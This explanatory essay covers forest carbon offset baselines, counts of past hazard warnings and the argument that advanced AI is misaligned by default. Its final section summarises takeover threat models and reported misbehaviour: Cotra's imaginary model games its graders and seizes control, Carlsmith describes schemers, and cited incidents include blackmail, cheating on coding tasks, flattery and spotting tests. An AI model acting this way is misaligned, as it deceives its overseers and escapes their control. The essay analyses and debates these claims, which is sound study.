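The exception was the Suruí project, on Indigenous land. Its developers forecast deforestation with a model that drew on residents' knowledge, and theirs was the only one of the 12 forecasts that was lower than the synthetic control. The project still failed, because loggers and miners invaded the territory. How well a project protects its forest is therefore a separate question from whether its developer exaggerated what would have happened without it.

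The second study covered Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia. In its published form in *Science*, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* examined 26 project sites and found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation. The preprint, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, gives the details. Six of the 26 sites showed some evidence of a reduction, including half of those in Peru but none of those in Africa. The team also estimated average effects per project with two different sets of comparison forests:

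| Region | Clearing forecast by developers (hectares a year) | Estimated reduction, first set | Estimated reduction, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 3,661 | 686 (p = 0.10) | 1,269 (p = 0.01) |
| Colombia | 2,550 | 49 (p = 0.61) | 137 (p = 0.34) |
| Africa | 2,700 | 412 (p = 0.26) | 258 (p = 0.33) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the projects had achieved nothing. The African results are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with a saving of several hundred hectares a year, so they don't prove that the projects were useless. The evidence that the forecasts were too high is stronger, since even the largest estimate, for Peru, is only about a third of the clearing that developers had forecast.

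Developers of the 18 projects with enough public information had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that real reductions backed 5.5 million of these, or 6.2%.

### Studies that found larger effects

In *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* (2022), Guizar‐Coutiño, Jones and colleagues reached a more favourable result for 40 projects in nine countries. They divided satellite maps into squares about 30 metres across and paired squares inside each project with squares elsewhere in the same country and forest type. The pairs had similar elevation, slope, and distance from towns and recent clearing. Deforestation was 47% lower inside the projects in the first five years (95% confidence interval 24% to 68%). They found reduced deforestation in 11 of the 12 Brazilian projects that West's team had studied.

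The two results conflict less than they seem to, because 47% is a share of the clearing that would really have happened, while credits depend on the clearing that developers forecast. In the invented example, a project that halved the true threat of 350 hectares would save 175 hectares, and the other 175 would still be cleared. Its developer, having forecast 1,000, would claim 1,000 − 175 = 825 hectares, nearly five times the real saving. All 40 projects together saved only 66,754 hectares in five years, about 0.8% of their area, and seven projects in countries with high deforestation accounted for 74% of those savings.

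Guizar‐Coutiño and colleagues could not compare trends before the projects began, because Verra's rules exclude recently cleared land from a project and so every square started with no clearing. They also note that conservation groups had often worked in these places for years, so some of the 47% may be due to that earlier work.

Malan, Carmenta and Gsottbauer (2024) also found a benefit in *Evaluating the impacts of a large-scale voluntary REDD+ project in Sierra Leone*, a study of one project in the Gola forest. They found that the project slowed deforestation by 30% compared with communities outside it, at a cost of about $1.12 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

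*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest synthetic control test so far, covering 52 projects in 12 countries. About 32% of the projects clearly reduced deforestation, and about 17% lost more forest than their comparison areas, according to Asianet Newsable's *Study reveals most forest-based carbon credits lack real climate impact*. Only 19% met the targets they had reported (Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*). iDiv, a German research centre that took part in the study, stressed that many of the underperforming projects still delivered some of the benefit they claimed.

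### The dispute over the comparison forests

In January 2023 the Guardian reported, based on the first three of these studies, that more than 90% of Verra's rainforest credits were worthless. Verra replied that both West studies were "patently unreliable". It objected that the studies matched forests on physical features such as slope and distance from a state capital, and ignored farming practices and the local economy. It also argued that the comparison forests were under little threat, whereas developers choose places where the threat is serious.

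Verra judged the study by Guizar‐Coutiño and colleagues mostly reliable, although it matched on only four physical features and, like the unfavourable studies, had no measure of the local economy. If that omission invalidates the unfavourable studies, it should also cast serious doubt on this favourable one.

The most detailed criticism is *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023), for which Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues reran much of the six-country analysis. Several of them worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one sat on a Verra advisory group, but their tests still deserve an answer.

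Some projects were poorly matched with their comparison areas. One project in Congolese rainforest had four comparison areas, three of them in savanna and the fourth over 600 km away. The whole project lay inside a logging concession and was meant to stop the logging, but none of its comparison areas was in a logging concession. For more than 80% of projects, there was also less clearing within 10 km of the comparison areas than within 10 km of the project, which would make the projects look less effective than they were. Two projects in Peru and all those in Colombia had comparison areas on the other side of the Andes, where crops, diseases and access to markets are very different.

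West's team had accepted a match if, at the end of the test period, the gap in clearing was below 0.5% of the project's area. Mitchard and colleagues noted that ten projects had lost less than 0.5% of their forest in all the years before they started, so for these the permitted error was larger than the total loss to be predicted. Of 30 sites, 24 failed at least one of two stricter tests. Small changes to the method also had large effects. Removing one step in the selection of comparison forests reversed the result for seven sites. One Colombian project went from losing 7,000 hectares less than its control to losing 2,500 hectares more.

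One objection to the satellite data is that they understate how much clearing a project prevents. If the satellite detects a share d of real clearing and wrongly reports clearing in a share f of intact forest, the measured difference in clearing between two equal areas is the true difference multiplied by (d − f). In wet tropical forest, d is about 0.83 and f about 0.002, so if a project prevented 50 hectares of clearing, the data would show 41. In the drier forests of southern Africa, one study put d at 0.19 and f at 0.08, so the data would show less than 6.

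This is a strong reason to distrust the African results, but applying the correction everywhere in Africa gives implausible numbers. A measured saving of about 414 hectares a year would become nearly 3,800, more than the 2,700 hectares of clearing that developers had forecast. Poor detection is also less of a problem for judging whether clearing was speeding up, because a satellite that consistently misses most clearing should still show whether the rate is rising. *The REDD controversy*, by the carbon credit rating company Calyx Global, examined a Tanzanian project that Mitchard's team had used as an example. The rate of clearing there rose by at most 20% in the six years before the project, and not at all in the four years before crediting began. If satellite data show no increase, a developer needs other evidence to forecast a steep rise.

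Mitchard and colleagues also found two errors in how West's team calculated credits. The team had compared real savings with the number of credits developers expected, which was higher than the number Verra later issued, and had used the wrong period for some forecasts. Correcting both errors raised the share of credits backed by real savings from 6.1% to 9.8%.

West and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They dropped five of 31 sites because of poor matches, and they compared working projects with places where developers later started projects. This second check largely answers the complaint about threat, since developers had chosen both groups. The average effects ranged from 92 hectares a year saved to an extra 103 hectares a year lost, and none was statistically significant.

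In the 2025 article, West and colleagues replied to the claim that developers understand local conditions better. They wrote that developers almost always build baselines from satellite images, without input from local people. Among nine projects that tested their models against past clearing, the most accurate model scored 11.7% and three scored below 1%. But they accepted that results can depend on the method and that no single way of estimating the counterfactual is definitive.

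The critics are right that these studies cannot reliably show which individual projects worked, but they have done much less to defend the forecasts. In the invented example, even if the comparison forests had understated the threat by half and 700 hectares would have been lost without the project, the project would have saved 400 hectares, not the 700 the developer claimed. Verra's *Response to new West et al. study in Science magazine* objected that the study covered only 24 of 93 registered projects. That was a fair point in 2023, but Tang and colleagues have since found the same overstatement in a sample more than twice as large.

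### Why the forecasts were too high

West and colleagues suggested three reasons why the deforestation forecasts were too high: developers relied on alarming past trends, rules kept baselines fixed for ten years while conditions changed, and some developers may have deliberately inflated their forecasts. The first two can be honest mistakes. An unexpected national decline in deforestation explains much of the error in Brazil, but the other six countries had no comparable decline, and the forecasts there were still too high.

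Developers could choose a convenient forecast from a wide range. Teo and colleagues calculated baselines for 2,794 countries and regions using about four billion combinations of commonly permitted methods and data. For the typical region, the standard deviation of the results was 171% of their average. When the team tested the methods on past data, the typical forecast missed the actual rate of deforestation by 78%. Under the old rules, developers also chose the reference region from which they projected clearing. Calyx Global's *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD* describes how some drew its borders to suit themselves.

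Forecasts of clearing can be too high even if nobody manipulates them. Suppose an approved method overstates clearing by 300 hectares in half of all forests and understates it by 300 in the other half. Developers will register projects in the first half, where they are profitable, and avoid the second. Every registered project's forecast will then be 300 hectares too high, even though the method is right on average across all forests.

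### Baselines from a third party

Verra released a new method, VM0048, in November 2023. Developers who use it no longer write their own forecasts of unplanned clearing. Instead, outside specialists estimate total clearing for a region from its recent history, map where the risk is highest and assign each project a share. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* compares this to dividing one pie, because a larger share for one project leaves less for the rest. The method does not cover planned clearing, such as a landowner's decision to turn a forest into a plantation.

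Early evidence on the new method is encouraging. *Fewer Credits, More Credibility* (Pankhurst, 2025) applied it retrospectively to Colombian projects. The baselines were 80% lower on average (range 59% to 94%), and the predicted savings were close to independent estimates. Verra's defenders dispute the family of methods behind those estimates, but a second comparison had a similar result. *A first look at VM0048*, written by Brady, Brady and colleagues for the rating agency BeZero, found that provisional maps for four Brazilian states would greatly reduce the number of credits and bring many baselines closer to the agency's own.

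A baseline can also be too low. If the forecast in the invented example fell by 80%, from 1,000 hectares to 200, it would be below the 300 hectares that people actually cleared. The project would then earn nothing, even though it had saved 50 hectares. BeZero expects some projects to become unprofitable unless credit prices rise.

The new method still relies on past clearing. Pankhurst warns that it cannot account for changes that historical trends do not reflect, and West and colleagues made the same point about regional baselines in 2020. A third party using Brazil's record up to 2004 would have missed the later decline, just as the developers did. Developers still decide where to start projects. Verra publishes provisional maps so that they can judge whether a project is feasible, but they can also use the maps to look for places where the risk is overstated. The regional total limits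 the damage this can do but does not prevent it.

The third parties are not entirely separate from the market either. In May 2026 Verra chose three providers for the maps, including Space Intelligence, where Mitchard and several co-authors on the rebuttal had worked (Verra 2026). Verra and the providers share the fee that developers pay for the data. This is still a clear improvement on the old arrangement, because a provider mapping a whole region has less reason to favour any one project.

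It will take years to find out how well the method works in practice. Verra's *REDD projects in many major geographies now able to move ahead* gave the first quarter of 2027 as the expected date for provisional maps of Kenya and Zambia, whose sparse, dry forests are hard to map. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets quality standards for credits, approved the method, though four of the 26 members of its expert panel reportedly disagreed (Verra).

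Another remedy is to set the baseline afterwards, from what happened in comparison forests. This would account for unexpected changes, and Verra already uses a version of it for projects that improve logging practices. But someone could damage the comparison forests to make a project look better, and the project could displace clearing into them, a form of the spillover that complicated the Y2K comparisons. Investors would also have to invest without knowing how many credits a given amount of protection would earn.

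## What counts of many past warnings show

Researchers could check dozens of deforestation forecasts at once because developers had written them to common rules and satellites measured the results. Most default claims have no such uniform record, so people usually judge how often warnings come true from famous cases. They will expect alarms to be false if they remember the famine forecasts for the 1970s, and true if they remember the ozone hole. A few researchers have counted past warnings instead, but the share they judged correct ranges from none to well over half.

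### Why famous cases mislead

People remember warnings that came before a disaster or a narrow escape, and warnings that were spectacularly wrong. They forget warnings that a regulator dealt with quietly, or after which nothing much happened. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings and 100 are right. If the public remembers half of the correct warnings and one in 20 of the mistaken ones, it will remember 50 correct and 45 mistaken warnings. More than half of the warnings it remembers will have been right, compared with 10% of all the warnings issued.

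Authors can introduce the same bias by choosing cases based on their outcomes. Clarke and Eddy, in *Warnings*, profile people who foresaw disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident but were ignored. To learn how to recognise such people, readers would also need to know how many similar people gave warnings that proved wrong. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor (2018) thinks the pair are better than average at choosing warnings to investigate, but doubts that they explained how they did it. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* has the opposite bias, because it collects only alarms the organisation considers baseless.

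News coverage also affects which warnings people think were right, because readers who never hear of a refutation may go on counting a mistaken warning as correct. In *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017) examined 156 newspaper-covered studies that linked a disease to a risk factor or biological marker. They compared each one with a later meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Of the studies that were the first on their question, 35 did not hold up. Newspapers had published 234 articles about those 35 studies, but only four articles reported a refutation. All four were about a 2003 study linking a gene to depression in people under stress, which 50 articles had originally covered.

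### The reference-class problem

Even with a complete record of past warnings, an evaluator would still have to decide which ones to compare a new warning with. Any claim belongs to many reference classes, and the share of warnings that came true can differ widely between them.

Suppose a newspaper reports the first study to link a certain gene to Parkinson's disease. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues counted a study as confirmed if the meta-analysis agreed with it and the reported effect was no more than twice as large as the pooled one. Overall, 76 of the 156 studies passed, or 49%. But the new study belongs to at least two narrower classes:

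- Among studies that were the first on their question, 18 of 53 passed, or 34%.
- Among studies of neurological diseases, 26 of 41 passed, or 63%.

Both classes are reasonable, but they give opposite answers about whether the new finding is probably right. Counting only first studies of neurological diseases would fit the new study better, but each added condition leaves fewer cases to count, and with enough conditions the only case left is the claim itself.

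Asking why the rates differ helps in choosing between them. First studies tend to exaggerate effects, and newspapers never covered one that found no effect, so the first studies they reported were especially likely to be flukes. Neurology had a better record partly because fewer of its reported studies were first studies. That advantage doesn't apply to the new gene study, so 34% is probably the better starting point. In most disputes about default claims, however, nobody has the data for such a comparison. People who predicted that nuclear weapons would spread widely, for example, had only four nuclear powers to reason from.

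### The 88 alleged false alarms

The precautionary principle is the idea that regulators should sometimes act on a suspected hazard before the evidence is conclusive. Critics say that it leads to needless regulation. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

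They defined a regulatory false positive as a case in which regulators acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk did not exist. On the scale they used, high confidence starts at 67%. Only four cases met the definition:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
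| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four cases involved animal studies, and the other two were forecasts of particular events. In 1977, US regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it does not cause it in people. The US Food and Drug Administration approved no new uses of food irradiation for about two decades after animal studies raised concerns, although later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. One of the forecasts came from the US Department of Agriculture, which expected Southern leaf corn blight to ruin much of the 1971 harvest and decided that farmers should plant more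 corn. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

The swine flu case began in January 1976, when 12 soldiers at an army base in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. Only 40 million of some 200 million Americans received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December over a possible link to a rare neurological disease. The virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, and the vaccine can't explain why, because four-fifths of Americans were still unvaccinated.

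Hansen and Tickner still doubt that vaccinating was clearly wrong. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans, and every new strain seen until then had led to a major epidemic. A forecast can be wrong even if acting on it was reasonable. Hansen and Tickner do fault officials for giving too little attention to dissent and to alternatives, such as stockpiling the vaccine until the danger was clearer.

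### What the figure of four leaves out

Four out of 88 is 4.5%, but this depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. If all 32 undecided cases proved harmless, the share would rise to 41%. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false too would bring it to 53%. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is one of those 11, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Large studies found no link, so it was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it did harm by frightening British parents into refusing the vaccine.

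The standard for calling a risk real was also looser than the standard for calling it false. Cox (2007) made this criticism in *Regulatory False Positives*, about the journal article that introduced the classification. He objected that it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and uncertain statistical links as known causes. Such criteria could label a risk as real even if it did not exist. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but remain confident that few are genuine false positives.

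A real risk can also be much smaller than the warning suggested. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. But the official assessment that reported this damage also found that most forests were not known to be suffering. It gives little support to a prediction that American forests in general would die without pollution controls.

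The most serious limit is that the list includes only cases that somebody had already called false alarms. The count therefore measures the critics' accuracy, not the regulators'. The same list could result from very different regulatory error rates. If regulators had acted on 1,000 warnings and critics had found every false one, four false positives would mean an error rate of 0.4%. If regulators had acted on only 200 warnings and critics had found a tenth of the false ones, there would be 40 false positives and an error rate of 20%.

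For the same reason, the list can't show that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, which are real hazards that regulators failed to act on. That comparison needs a count of false negatives too. The European Environment Agency's two volumes on early warnings contain 34 case studies, and the agency's *More or less precaution?* says that five of them describe precautionary action. But the editors were looking for lessons from late responses, and the first volume contained only false negatives. They had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none that they considered suitable. This is mild evidence that clear examples are hard to find, but it doesn't show how often regulators make either kind of error.

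### Warnings from 1948 to 1971

Allan Mazur, a sociologist and engineer at Syracuse University, avoided this problem in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) by including warnings whether or not anyone had called them false. He drew on cases that Edward Lawless published in 1977. Lawless's team had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about technology alarmed part of the public, and chose 45 to study in detail. They meant the selection to be representative but did not follow strict criteria. Mazur re-examined 31 health warnings from this collection, including those about asbestos, DDT and thalidomide, with at least 30 years of further evidence.

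He judged 18 of the 31 warnings valid, or 58%. For a random sample, the range of uncertainty would be about 41% to 74%, but the cases were not chosen at random, so the real uncertainty is larger. Lawless also drew on episodes that had made the news. The book's publisher quotes a reviewer in *Choice*, a magazine for librarians, who notes that no comparable study exists of warnings that received little attention and later proved true.

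Mazur also looked for early signs that separated true warnings from false ones. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources by the journalist J. W. Anderson, warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often true than those from a government official or a campaign group. Warnings were also more often true if other health threats were not already in the news. Those that journalists or campaigners tried to get more coverage for were no more or less likely to be true, so hype is not a reason to believe or dismiss a warning.

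These signs are plausible, but Mazur found them by looking back at the same 31 cases, so we can learn how well they predict only by testing them on new warnings. They also have notable exceptions, such as Rachel Carson's warning about DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962). It failed both tests because she wrote as a journalist and citizen, soon after scares about thalidomide and contaminated cranberries, yet Hansen and Tickner classify DDT as a real risk.

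Careful researchers can also disagree about the same cases. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur as a source for seven of their 88 alleged false alarms, but they classified none of the seven as a false positive. They judged two, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, to be real risks. They list the 1959 cranberry scare, which Resources calls false, as undecided. Some of these differences arise because Mazur asked whether a health warning was true, while Hansen and Tickner asked whether a regulation had been unnecessary.

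### A count that found no accurate warnings

Green (2011), in the unpublished paper *The Global Warming Alarm*, reached a far more sceptical conclusion. Green and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong gathered 71 suggested parallels to warnings about climate change and kept 26 that involved forecasts of human-caused environmental catastrophe, support from experts and calls for strong action. They judged none of the 26 forecasts to be accurate.

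The statistician Andrew Gelman checked two cases he knew something about. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), he pointed out that the project had scored the warning about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes, as wrong in direction. That would mean radon prevents deaths, but it is usually thought to cause several thousand additional cancers a year in the United States. Hansen and Tickner count radon as a real risk. The project had also asked experts for examples of "widespread alarm", a phrase that probably brings false alarms to mind more readily than warnings that proved correct.

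A more serious problem is that Green counts a forecast as failed if the predicted disaster did not happen, even though governments had acted in 23 of the 26 cases and may have prevented some of the disasters. Mazur's count does not have this problem, because he judged whether each hazard was real.

### What rate to use for a new claim

None of these counts gives a rate that applies directly to a new default claim. Mazur's 58% and the 49% for newspaper-reported studies are close, but Mazur counted technologies that had caused public alarm, while the newspaper sample included studies of genes and brain scans that called for no action. A starting probability between one-third and two-thirds that the hazard exists seems defensible for a well-publicised health warning based on published research. These counts are hardly relevant to warnings about famine, war or an entirely new technology.

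A default claim can be false even if the hazard is real, because the harm must also be as large as the warning says, and people must not prevent it by means other than the proposed action. If a hazard has a 58% chance of being real, and a real hazard of this kind has a 50% chance of causing the predicted harm without the proposed action, the default claim has a 29% chance of being true.

The choice of reference class matters most when there is little other evidence. Suppose one person's reference class gives the claim a starting probability of one-third and another's gives it two-thirds. Evidence that favours the claim by 1.5 to 1 moves them to 43% and 75%, so they still disagree about whether it is probably true. Evidence that favours it by 9 to 1 moves them to 82% and 95%.

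## The argument that advanced AI will be misaligned by default

Mazur counted health warnings about products and substances that already existed. Most warnings about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, concern systems powerful enough to overpower humanity, which nobody has built. The case for misalignment by default therefore depends on reasoning about how companies train AI. Its two best-known versions both predict catastrophe, but they exclude different things from the baseline.

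### Takeover "without specific countermeasures"

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), the researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that AI would more likely than not take control from humanity if three assumptions held:

- Companies race to train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity.
- The training methods of the time, which reward a model when people or automatic checks approve of its work, can produce an AI that does advanced scientific research on its own.
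- Companies put real effort into everyday safety but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

She then followed an imaginary model called Alex through four steps:

1. Alex learns a great deal about its own situation, including who grades its work and what mistakes they make. An AI that can do AI research could hardly avoid learning this.
2. Because graders make mistakes, a false or manipulative answer sometimes earns more reward than an honest one. Training therefore favours what Cotra calls "playing the training game", which means doing whatever earns the most reward, even when Alex knows that people would object.
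3. The company puts many copies of Alex to work, and research speeds up until people can no longer follow it. Seizing control then becomes the surest way to get high rewards. If Alex has some other goal instead, it would probably still achieve more of it without human control.
4. If the company catches an early attempt and penalises it, the penalty may teach Alex to wait for a better opportunity.

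To illustrate the second step with numbers, suppose graders prefer the honest answer in 990 of 1,000 training tasks and a false one in the other 10. A model that is always honest gets 990 top marks, and one that plays the training game gets 1,000. If the company corrects nine of the ten grading mistakes, the scores are 999 and 1,000. If it corrects all ten, both models score 1,000, so the rewards don't favor the honest one.

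This argument shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but training doesn't always find that behaviour. Some researchers told Cotra that honesty might come more naturally to a model, perhaps because it is simpler. She thought it risky to rely on this, but wrote that she was not confident in her conclusion.

Cotra's baseline includes a fair amount of safety work. Alex's company hires more thoughtful graders, asks Alex to explain its choices, tests it in situations that tempt it to misbehave and penalises any bad behaviour it finds. The baseline leaves out training based on a model's internal computations, advanced methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, and a pause in development. Any of these could count as the intervention. She did not think preventing a takeover was necessarily very hard.

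She made the first and third assumptions "not because I believe they are true" but to show what further safety work would need to achieve. Quoting her conclusion as a forecast would repeat the mistake people made with RCP8.5. But she warned that competition between companies and countries could make both assumptions true.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote its main passages in order to attack them. The argument has four steps:

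1. Developers don't write an AI's motives. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to improve its score, and motives develop along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict.
2. The motives of a mature AI are therefore "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its developers trained it.
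3. AI will not stop improving at the human level, as MIRI also argues in *The Problem*. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at everything, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own aims.
4. Engineers can test their safety methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone. The methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough.

This baseline includes all known safety methods and years of trial and error on weaker systems. It excludes future technical breakthroughs and a worldwide halt. According to S.K.'s chapter summary in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the last part of the book calls for international coordination to stop anyone from building superintelligence before researchers solve alignment.

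| | Cotra | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is catastrophe by default? | More likely than not | Almost certain |
| Safety work in the baseline | Everyday methods of 2022 | All known methods |
| What would count as the intervention | Methods aimed at preventing takeover, or a pause | A halt until someone makes a breakthrough |
| If companies adopt the best known methods | The claim no longer applies | The claim still applies |

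The last row matters most for testing the claims. If careful companies built a superintelligence with the best methods known today and nothing went wrong, Yudkowsky and Soares would be mistaken, but Cotra's claim would remain untested.

### Three meanings of "alignment by default"

Optimists often reply that AI will be aligned by default, and they can mean at least three things by this.

Some people argue that intelligence itself guarantees good behaviour. If there are moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent AI might discover them and act on them. The opposing view, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. An AI could understand morality perfectly and not care about it, as seems to be true of some people. Even an AI that did care might conclude that morality does not favour human survival.

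Others mean that ordinary training produces good goals. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and developers then train them to act as a helpful character. Barnett and colleagues expect this training to work much like upbringing. They point out that people raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* objects that the writing models learn from contains no examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model trained to that level would have to extrapolate how its character would behave.

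The third meaning is that companies will do enough safety work anyway, because customers don't want AI that deceives them. Barnett and colleagues argue that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released each model, noticed problems and fixed them. Cotra also expected companies to fix the problems they could see, but she doubted that this would remove a motive the model had reason to hide.

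Some people who seem to disagree about AI are using different baselines. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of a takeover at 60% with ordinary training alone, 20% with the safety work companies would do anyway, and 5% with a large extra effort. One can say takeover is likely by default and the other that it is unlikely by default, even though they agree on every number.

Many real disputes about misalignment are partly about how companies will respond to the risk. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Steven Byrnes (2026) observes that people who study language models often expect a catastrophe, if one comes, to result from haste, carelessness or bad actors. They could accept Cotra's conditional argument and still think takeover unlikely, because they expect companies to do more than she assumes in her baseline. Developers have already begun to examine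 models' internal workings for signs that a model knows it is being tested. But Byrnes notes that companies still sometimes accidentally reward cheating during training. An expected-response baseline should include such mistakes as well as the better methods.

Barnett and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, expect companies to keep testing and correcting their models. The two sides disagree about whether that will work.

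### Byrnes on why the two sides talk past each other

Byrnes, who works on the alignment of superintelligence, thinks that the two sides are also talking about different machines. He accepts both of these claims:

- Anyone who thinks carefully about superintelligence will find good reasons to expect it to be ruthless and deceptive, unless someone invents a breakthrough in alignment.
- Anyone who thinks carefully about current language models will find good reasons to believe that existing safety methods are adequate now and "may well continue to be adequate".

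He can accept both because he doesn't expect language models to become superintelligent. He thinks some other kind of AI will, one that learns mainly by pursuing an objective rather than imitating people.

Byrnes criticises both sides. Language models are friendly in some situations and hostile or strange in others. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably infer from this that future AI might be badly misaligned, but not that it definitely will be. Researchers who study language models, he says, often assume that these models will build up new knowledge without human help. Byrnes argues that a model can do this only if it has some way to check which of its ideas are right. In practice that would be an objective to maximise, and the more a model learned from it, the less it would keep of the friendliness it had learned from human writing.

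This explains why evidence from chatbots so rarely changes the mind of someone worried about superintelligence. But it reconciles the two sides only if language models and superintelligence are separate. If companies reach superintelligence by training language models further, both of Byrnes's claims will apply to the same system, and the second will hold only until the further training undermines it. One commenter suggested that language models could help invent the other kind of AI, and Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle. If they did, the safety of language models would matter even on his view.

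### Whether most possible goals are bad

Behind both versions of the argument is the idea that good goals are a small target. Joe Carlsmith examined a precise form of it in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer, in his terms, is an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. The "counting argument" goes as follows:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, such as doing what its users ask.
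2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because whatever it wants, it can score well now and pursue that goal later.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers that score well than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith gave more weight to a weaker conclusion. He thought a model could become a schemer in so many ways that people should take the possibility seriously unless they had a reason to think training would avoid it.

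Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always memorise their training examples and fail on new ones. Their example was a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. Countless functions give the right answer to all 992 and arbitrary answers to the rest. If training picked one of these at random, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of answering any given new problem correctly. Yet real networks learn to add. Networks that fail on new examples exist, but ordinary training somehow avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that had near-perfect scores on the training examples and did no better than chance on new ones.

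According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake in this argument is to treat every possibility as equally likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the line's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint. Similarly, the share of AI goals that are good depends on how one lists the goals, and no way of listing them is obviously right.

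How training selects among the goals matters more. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the argument to the creationist calculation that a working protein could almost never arise at random. Gradient descent does not pick goals at random any more than evolution picks proteins that way.

A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* replied that friendly goals would be rare on almost any list of possible goals, unless someone built a lot of specific information into it. That is probably true. Training does supply a lot of specific information, because developers grade a vast number of answers, but this information may not distinguish the intended goal from others that would earn the same grades.

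The comparison with addition is weakest on this point. Researchers can tell that the network learned to add because it solved new problems, but a schemer would also pass such a test. Cotra stressed that her imaginary model takes over because it generalises *well* and keeps maximising reward in new circumstances, as it did in training. The success of neural networks is therefore good evidence that training doesn't produce arbitrary behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't produce schemers.

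Belrose and Pope also gave direct reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. For example, small changes in a network's input tend to change its output only a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour completely on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. Evidence about what training favours should count for much more than the number of possible goals. The counting argument shows that good behaviour in training doesn't prove good goals, but it can't justify calling good goals "vanishingly unlikely".

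### Whether the claim can be tested

Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about today's AI, which makes it "functionally unfalsifiable". In the book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident that they say their theory predicts, including a model that blackmailed people, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these faults are rare and recognisably human, not signs of alien motives. They add that millions of people see models behave in a friendly way every day, and that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss this evidence because companies trained the models to be friendly. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

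S.K. replies that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model with bad goals would gain nothing by trying. Both sides would therefore expect to see no attempts. Cotra predicted this stalemate in 2022. She wrote that if safety work succeeds, researchers will train out one bad behaviour after another until they stop finding any. They would see the same thing if models learned to recognise the tests. She saw no obvious experiment that both sides would accept, because nobody can safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over.

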